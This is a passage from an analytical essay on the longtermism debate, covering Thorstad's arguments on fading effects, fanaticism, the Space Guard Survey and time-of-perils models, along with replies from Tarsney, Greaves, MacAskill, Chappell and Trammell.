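He also considers a future in which computers powered by whole stars run vast numbers of happy simulated minds. If he gives this future a probability of one in a million, and fast settlement one in a hundred, the minimum rises to about 160 billion units. An anonymous reviewer suggested that these two probabilities might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney thinks that is overconfident but admits that such judgements are partly subjective.

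Uncertainty about r also thickens the tail of the distribution. If every rate between zero and 1% a year is equally likely, the chance that an effect lasts more than t years is about 100/t for large t, which is the borderline 1/x case. The effect then has a one in 10,000 chance of lasting a million years. If we knew that r was 0.5%, the chance would be less than one in 10²⁰⁰⁰. So fading gives thin tails only if we can be very confident that r is not close to zero, and studies that follow effects for decades or centuries cannot make us that confident.

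The possibility of a low r adds to a project's expected value only if the project makes a difference in the worlds where r is low. Grilo (2024), in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, expects that reducing near-term risk mostly makes slightly better worlds more likely and does little to raise the chance of an astronomically valuable one. In Tarsney's model, the civilisations that need the project to survive may be those with a high r. If every civilisation with an r of 10⁻⁶ would have survived the next thousand years anyway, the project changes the outcome only where r is 10⁻³, and the extra thousand years of expected duration disappear.

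Tarsney's calculation leaves out this possibility because it uses the probabilities for surviving civilisations in general. How much this omission matters depends on whether a civilisation can be in great danger now and very safe later.

### The nontrivial probability gambit

Thorstad's critics rely heavily on this kind of uncertainty. They mostly respond to his work on extinction risk. In that work, he argues that astronomical value requires a "time of perils", a period of high risk that soon gives way to very low risk for a very long time.

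The philosopher Richard Chappell (2025) argues in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that this hypothesis can matter even if it is unlikely, because "you only need one" credible model with extremely high stakes. If a low-stakes model deserves 99% credence, the remaining 1% in a high-stakes model can still make the expected stakes high, unless an equally credible possibility of enormous harm cancels it out.

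Other critics suggest specific probabilities. The forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* gives a 5% or 10% chance that something, such as a benign superintelligent AI or settlement in space, will secure humanity's long-term survival. In a comment on the post, Chappell praises Tarsney for considering a range of values for r and says Thorstad doesn't do this adequately.

Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, supposes a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable, and a 10% chance that humanity, once saved from one catastrophe, would survive long enough to achieve it. Together these cut the value of preventing extinction only about a hundredfold. The blogger also objects to any argument that probabilities fall in proportion to the size of the stakes, because a small chance that they don't can make the expected value huge. If this objection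 is right, it applies directly to rapid diminution. A commenter, Arepo, replies that in the real world the expected payoff of an offer often declines as the promised reward grows, and sees no reason why astronomical offers should be different.

On Tarsney's figures, if humanity stays on Earth, even a 10% chance of lasting safety, with r at zero, is worth only 0.6 units, which is less than public health is worth. If humanity is certain to settle space, a 10% chance that r is 10⁻⁶ is worth nearly five million units. Public health is worth more only if the probability of both settlement and an r that low is below about one in 47 million, assuming that other possibilities contribute little.

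Thorstad replied in December 2025 with a blog post, *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. The "gambit" is to answer his doubts about a strong claim by assigning the claim a nontrivial probability, without giving much new evidence for it. He objects that anyone can name extreme possibilities, such as a dictator named Carol who will torture everyone for a very long time. He says we should respond by asking how plausible each story is, rather than by inventing a kind dictator to cancel her out.

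Thorstad also says that very low probabilities are normal for detailed claims about the far future, because most of these claims are incompatible with one another. The versions of the time of perils hypothesis that give the highest values claim that risk is now 10–20% a century, that it will fall within a few centuries to a ten-thousandth of that or less, and that it will then stay low for perhaps a billion years. He does not find it obvious that the probability of all three claims being true is near 1%, or even near 10⁻¹⁵.

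His third point is that each use of the gambit lowers the expected value, and longtermists also use it to answer doubts about population size, decision theory and competing moral duties. How many times they can use it depends on the expected value they start with. Four independent discounts of 99% would reduce Tarsney's 47 million units for settlement at r = 10⁻⁶ to less than one. Bentham's Bulldog starts with 10⁵² future lives and could apply many more discounts.

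In the comments on Thorstad's post, Chappell replies that he used 1% only as an illustration. He was trying to explain how expected value works, not to persuade someone who thinks the probability is negligible. He complains that Thorstad's paper called the time of perils "probably false" as if that were enough to threaten the longtermist argument. He also finds the time of perils much more credible than Thorstad's invented dystopias.

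Chappell is right about the logic, which also applies to rapid diminution. Showing that the most likely model has a thin tail is not enough. Thorstad is right that someone still has to defend the probability of the other models. But his argument from the number of possible futures is weaker than it looks, because "Risk becomes very low and stays low" covers far more specific futures than "Carol becomes dictator." And if a single cause, such as settlement across many stars, keeps r low throughout, staying safe for a million years doesn't require separate luck each year.

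### Fanaticism

Tarsney thinks the case for longtermism survives the problem of fading if people should simply maximise expected value, because even a little credence in favourable assumptions is enough. But on some plausible views of the world, nearly all the expected value comes from tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. Philosophers call relying on such probabilities fanaticism, and many suspect that it is a mistake. Tarsney also suspects that longtermists should focus on the next thousands or millions of years, rather than billions or trillions.

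To measure how far a choice depends on such probabilities, he suggests removing the best and worst outcomes of each option, up to some small probability, and checking whether the ranking changes. Removing outcomes with a total probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less might be enough to eliminate the long-run project's advantage. On more optimistic assumptions, the total needed might be 10⁻⁸ or more. The 47 units in his earlier calculation are at the pessimistic end. They depend on the $1 million making the difference to humanity's survival and on the one-in-a-million future coming about, and the probability of both is about 2 × 10⁻²⁰.

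Thorstad reports that Condorcet suggested ignoring probabilities of around 10⁻⁵, the mathematician Émile Borel 10⁻⁶, and the philosopher Bradley Monton 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. Greaves and MacAskill respond that the probabilities are much larger for society as a whole. They estimate that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would have at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. People already take precautions against a one-in-a-million risk of death, for example by wearing a helmet on a 35-mile cycle ride.

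Thorstad finds this more convincing when only ordinary uncertainty is involved. If the payoff also depends on a time of perils and on disputed philosophical claims, the combined probability could fall below even Monton's threshold. A single such discount of one in 100,000 would not be enough, because multiplying it by Tarsney's one-in-a-million probability of settlement with a very low r gives 10⁻¹¹, which is below Borel's threshold but well above Monton's.

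## Asteroid detection, extinction risk and the step from options to decisions

A bombed city recovers because people have reasons to rebuild it, but after human extinction nobody would be left to rebuild anything. Greaves and MacAskill rely on this difference to answer the worry that effects fade. They recommend looking for persistent states, which are conditions that tend to last for an extremely long time once the world enters them. If the world may soon settle into one of two persistent states, an action that makes the better one more likely has an expected effect that does not fade quickly.

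Extinction is their clearest example of a persistent state, since humans would almost certainly not evolve again. They also count survival as one, because they expect humanity to last a very long time if it avoids early extinction. They also discuss a world permanently controlled by an artificial superintelligence, whose goals could last as long as civilisation does.

Thorstad accepts the main point. "Not being extinct is a status that can last for a very long time," he writes, "if we play our cards right." The condition matters because survival, unlike extinction, can end.

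### The Space Guard Survey

Thorstad thinks swamping longtermism may have been true of the US Congress's decision in the 1990s to fund the Space Guard Survey, a search for dangerous asteroids. For about $70 million, astronomers mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide. Thorstad thinks his objections mostly don't apply to the survey. Its intended effect could last, scientists understand asteroid impacts well, and Congress already knew about the option. To judge whether the effect would be good, we only have to decide whether humanity's survival would be good.

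He estimates the survey's cost at about $7 per expected future life. His inputs are one large impact every 6,000 centuries, a one-in-a-million chance that an undetected impact would cause extinction, and 10¹³ future lives, the lowest estimate he cites. For a survey that protects humanity for one century, these give:

10¹³ × 1/6,000 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 1,700 lives

Dividing $70 million by 1,700 gives about $42,000 per life. We get the $7 figure only if we leave out the chance of an impact, which Thorstad says in a footnote that he included. Both figures also assume that a warning would always save humanity. If it had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, the cost would be $42 million per life, not the $7,000 he gives.

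On the lowest population estimate, the survey cost about ten times as much per life saved as bednets, which save a life for about $4,000. With 10¹⁴ future lives the costs are about equal, and with 10²⁴ the survey costs less than a ten-thousandth of a cent per life. The error doesn't harm Thorstad's main argument, because he offers the survey as a concession to longtermists, but the concession now depends on the number of future lives.

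Greaves and MacAskill use different inputs. They consider only asteroids more than 10 kilometres wide. They assume that an impact has a 1% chance of causing extinction and that a warning would reduce this chance by a twentieth. The table gives their estimates of lives saved per $100.

| Expected future lives | Past survey | Further detection today | Bednets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 0.05 | 0.00003 | 0.025 |
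| 10¹⁸ | 500 | 0.3 | 0.025 |
| 10²⁴ | 500 million | 300,000 | 0.025 |

With 10¹⁴ lives, their figure for the past survey is $2,000 per life, fairly close to the $4,200 that Thorstad's inputs give.

Further detection does much less good per dollar because astronomers have already found most of the large asteroids. The remaining chance that a large asteroid will hit Earth in the next century is about one in 150 million, and finding the rest could cost $1.2 billion. Spending that money on detection would do more good than spending it on bednets only if we expect about 10¹⁷ future lives or more. Humanity would reach that number on Earth if it were certain to last a billion years with 10 billion lives per century. Otherwise, the case for donating today relies on the possibility of space settlement or digital minds. Even a very small probability is enough, since Greaves and MacAskill's scenario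 for settling the solar system contains 10²⁷ lives, and a one-in-ten-billion chance of it adds 10¹⁷ expected lives.

### Why rare options can matter in many decisions

Even if swamping options are very rare, swamping longtermism could hold in most decisions, because one such option per decision may be enough. Suppose each option has a one-in-a-million chance of being a swamping option, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n options is swamping is then 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ. This is about 0.001% with a dozen options, 63% with a million, and over 99.99% with ten million.

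If we count everything a person could physically do, most decisions involve a vast number of options. Thorstad therefore appeals to option unawareness. He imagines someone fleeing attackers down an alley, who could stop them by breaking a steam pipe but doesn't think of it. Many decision theorists would not say this person chose wrongly. On their view, a person's options include only actions the person is, in some relevant sense, aware of.

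Thorstad applies this to a donor with $5,000 to spend on preventing childhood blindness. There may be seventeen children whose treatment, on exactly the right days, would greatly improve the world's long-term course, but no donor could find them. The donor instead chooses among perhaps half a dozen well-known charities, and Thorstad thinks it fairly implausible that giving to any of them is a swamping option.

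This works well for the blindness donor, but the calculation treats known options as a random sample of all possible options, whereas people search for good options and tell others about them. If a charity evaluator finds one swamping option and publishes it, millions of donors have that option, however rare such options are. Greaves and MacAskill therefore suggest paying for research to find more of them. Thorstad replies that this is a good remedy when a few hours of reading would be enough, but that he is concerned with deeper kinds of unawareness.

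### A donor who can give to anything

Trammell's main objection to Thorstad, in the forum thread that Mathers started, is that longtermists have already found an option with large expected effects on the far future. Any donor can give a dollar to the Planetary Society or the B612 Foundation, which support asteroid monitoring. Trammell says this does more than twice as much good in the long term as giving to GiveWell's best recommended charity does in the short term, even on relatively low estimates of the future's value. If so, longtermism holds in every decision about where to give money, and Thorstad's doubts about other options are irrelevant.

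Greaves and MacAskill's figures support the premise if we expect 10¹⁸ future lives, since further asteroid detection is then about twelve times better than bednets, but if we expect 10¹⁴, bednets are about 800 times better.

Another commenter, titotal, replied by quoting a recent post in which Thorstad wrote that cases like the Space Guard Survey "are more special than they may appear". Trammell answered that this misses the point, because the scope of longtermism depends on how many decisions it covers, and a special option can be available in a great many of them. Karthik Tadepalli asked why longtermists don't give to asteroid monitoring if the argument is sound, and complained that they use an easy case to defend their work on AI. Trammell replied that most longtermists think other options are even better, and that the asteroid example is meant for people who doubt those options.

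A commenter called David T, who is not Thorstad, challenged the premise, arguing that asteroid monitoring may already be fully funded and that, if AI is likely to end humanity soon, preventing an asteroid impact protects a much shorter future. Trammell called these arguments "perfectly reasonable" but said that Thorstad's paper doesn't make them.

Trammell is right about the logic, and Thorstad leaves room for swamping longtermism to be true of some present-day decisions. Thorstad could reply that, under his definition, a swamping option must beat the expected short-term effects of every possible option, including options nobody has thought of, so beating the best known charity is not strictly enough. But longtermism would then fail on a technicality. If asteroid monitoring is twelve times better than anything else a donor knows about, the donor's best option is still the one that is best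 for the far future.

### Minimal and expansive longtermism

Trammell's reply covers only decisions in which someone can move money or time to a different cause. Greaves and Tarsney point out that most decisions do not allow this. If a transport minister tried to give the transport budget to AI safety research, higher authorities or the courts would stop it.

Greaves and Tarsney call the more modest view minimal longtermism. It says that philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers should direct significantly more resources to reducing existential risks from technology, for reasons that concern the far future. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or a similarly bad, irreversible outcome. Expansive longtermism covers nearly all decisions. It also says that many other kinds of project would greatly improve the far future, and that all of this would remain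 true even if society spent more than half its income on the far future. Greaves and Tarsney think the standard arguments support only the minimal view.

The best argument for applying longtermism to a choice like what to eat for breakfast relies on indirect effects. A cheaper breakfast leaves more money for donations, and a nutritious one might make someone work better and so slightly raise economic growth. If growth affects humanity's prospects at all, and the future is vast enough, even this tiny effect could matter more than how the food tastes. Greaves and Tarsney call this the many levers argument, since population, education and cultural norms could work in the same way.

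Whether it succeeds depends on how much better existential risk reduction is than the best short-term charity. Suppose a choice of cereal has a one-in-a-million chance of sending an extra dollar to reducing existential risk. If a dollar spent that way does ten times as much good as a dollar spent on bednets, the choice is worth about two seconds of healthy life, counting 30 healthy years for each life saved. If it does 10¹⁵ times as much good, the choice is worth 250,000 lives. Greaves and Tarsney consider both small and enormous ratios reasonable, because estimates of the future population vary widely.

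The ratio also affects how much society should spend. In one of their examples, returns diminish logarithmically and the world now spends 0.001% of its income on existential risk. If extra spending on existential risk is ten times as valuable as giving the money to people in extreme poverty, the best share of income to spend on it is below 1%. If it is 10,000 times as valuable, the best share is about 71%.

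Thorstad can accept that longtermism is true of some donors and still reject the expansive view, as long as reducing existential risk is not astronomically valuable.

### If the risk of extinction is constant

Thorstad makes that case in *High risk, low reward*, a paper for the journal *Philosophy and Public Affairs*. He starts with a simple model in which every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century brings the same risk of extinction, h. The expected value of the future is then:

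v(1 − h) + v(1 − h)² + v(1 − h)³ + … = v(1 − h)/h

If the risk is 20% per century, which is close to some longtermists' estimates for this century, the future is worth only four centuries like the present one, compared with 999 if the risk is 0.1%.

Now suppose someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, from h to (1 − f)h, and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by fh. Survival secures this century's value, v, and the chance of a future worth v(1 − h)/h, which add up to v/h. The expected gain is therefore:

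fh × v/h = fv

Halving this century's risk has the same value whether it starts at 20% or 2%. A higher risk makes it more likely that humanity will need saving, but it also shortens the future that would be saved, and these two effects cancel out. Even eliminating this century's risk completely adds only one century's value.

In the model, the probability that preventing extinction has very large effects has the thin tail that Thorstad needs for rapid diminution. If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, humanity has about one chance in 70,000 of surviving another 50 centuries.

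Thorstad also considers more optimistic versions. The table gives the expected gain from reducing risk by a tenth, measured in centuries like the present one.

| Assumption | Risk of 20% | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant value | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Constant value, but the reduction applies to every century | 0.56 | 5.6 | 56 |
| Value grows in proportion to time | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
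| Value grows with the square of time | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |

The gain from reducing the danger to humanity can be very large if risk is low and value grows quickly, but not if risk stays at 20%. People who think the danger is great therefore have less reason to expect astronomical benefits from reducing it.

The same reasoning weakens the case for the Space Guard Survey. If humanity faces a constant risk of 20% per century from other causes, preventing an asteroid impact adds five centuries of human survival on average. With 10 billion lives per century, that is 5 × 10¹⁰ lives, and the survey's cost rises from $42,000 to about $8.4 million per life. The survey matches bednets only if the constant risk is roughly 0.01% per century or less. This supports David T's objection to Trammell. Thorstad notes in a footnote that high existential risk makes it less clear that survival would last, but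 he does not calculate the effect on his example.

A benefit can still be large enough to swamp short-term effects without being astronomical. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety would reduce existential risk by one in 100,000, though they admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence for this. In the constant-risk model, with 20% risk and 10 billion lives per century, this reduction is worth 500,000 lives, of which 400,000 come after this century. Spending the same money on bednets would save 250,000 lives. If their estimate is right, longtermism still holds for the donor, but the margin is much too small to extend it to everyday decisions such as what to eat for breakfast.

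### Thorstad's dilemma

In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad turns this result into a dilemma. If existential risks are high, preventing one catastrophe gains little because another is likely to follow. If they are low, dangers will be hard to find and prevent, so again the expected effect is small.

Thorstad supports the high-risk half with a model, but the low-risk half with only a sentence. Asteroids are a counterexample. They are one of the least likely causes of extinction this century, yet astronomers found nearly all the large ones for $70 million. How easy a danger is to find depends on the kind of danger as well as its probability. Thorstad could reply that asteroids are unusually predictable, unlike engineered pandemics and AI.

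He also argues that the industries behind these newer risks are too large for even wealthy donors to redirect. Members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible, put at least $30 million into OpenAI, hoping to make the industry safer. According to Thorstad, longtermists came to doubt the company's commitment to safety, and those on its board lost their seats after complaining in late 2023.

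### If the danger is temporary

The main reply to the high-risk half is the time of perils hypothesis, that today's high risk will soon fall for good. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad accepts that this could restore astronomical value. Suppose the risk is h for N centuries, including this one, and ℓ in every century after that. The gain from reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is then:

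fv[1 − (1 − h)ᴺ] + f × h(1 − h)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − ℓ)/ℓ

The first term is never more than v. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future. If h is 20% and ℓ is 0.01%, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth 200 centuries if the danger ends after this century, 160 if it lasts two centuries, and 27 if it lasts ten. If the danger lasts fifty centuries, the same reduction is worth only 0.1, because humanity would probably die out before reaching safety anyway.

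*Extinction risk and longtermism* gives a reason to expect the danger to be brief. Some risks, such as nuclear war, accumulate for as long as people are exposed to them. Others are transition risks, which come from a one-time change. A constant annual rate is the wrong model for transition risks. Even a rate of 0.1% per year would leave less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years, which the post describes as much too pessimistic.

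Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown why risk should fall so far. People who think risk is high usually blame new technology, and future technology will be more powerful still. The astronomer Carl Sagan and the philosopher Toby Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad thinks their accounts lack detail. He tests the idea with political unity, one of the virtues Ord hopes for. A world government would have 20 times as many people to protect as a country with 5% of the world's population, and less than seven times as many as China or India. Reducing risk might therefore be up to 20 times as important to a world government as to these countries, but a fall from 20% to 0.01% is a 2,000-fold reduction.

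He takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so a society that allocates its resources well will spend increasing amounts on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, this can eventually push risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that consumption causes the risk in the model, whereas most people who worry about extinction blame technology. Safety research can also create dangers, since a country that can push asteroids away from Earth can push them towards it. And countries may not spend well, because each would prefer that others pay for everyone's safety.

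Settling space is another possible way to make humanity safer. *Space settlement and the time of perils* defends this idea against Thorstad, arguing that a widely distributed species is more likely to survive. Some critics reply that space settlements would still be physically vulnerable, and even some supporters think that dangerous information could reach the settlements.

Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the danger, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage every other risk, because he says the question is too complicated for one paper. That leaves a large gap, since many longtermists rely on this possibility. In the Mathers thread, a commenter called JWS finds it odd that people rely on it when they are also pessimistic about making AI safe. But the two beliefs are compatible. Someone can think that AI will probably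 destroy humanity and also that, if it doesn't, it will prevent almost everything else that could. In the model, that means a high h, a small N and a tiny ℓ, the combination that makes reducing risk most valuable.

### Preventing extinction or postponing it

In the same thread, Grilo explains why he doubts that reducing near-term risk makes an astronomically valuable future much more likely. The easiest way to reduce the risk of extinction in 2025, he writes, is to postpone extinction until 2026. If so, work on extinction risk shows rapid diminution too. Longtermists often multiply the probability of reaching lasting safety by the value of the future that would follow. Grilo knows of no model that shows how much reducing near-term risk raises that probability.

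In the time of perils model, surviving this century always improves humanity's chance of reaching safety, because the later risks are the same however humanity survives. Grilo questions whether this is realistic, and the answer probably differs from one danger to another. If astronomers deflect a large asteroid, the next one is unlikely to arrive for hundreds of thousands of years. But if a laboratory decides not to make a dangerous virus, another may make it the following year, in which case the delay helps only if people use the time to develop a vaccine or ban the research.
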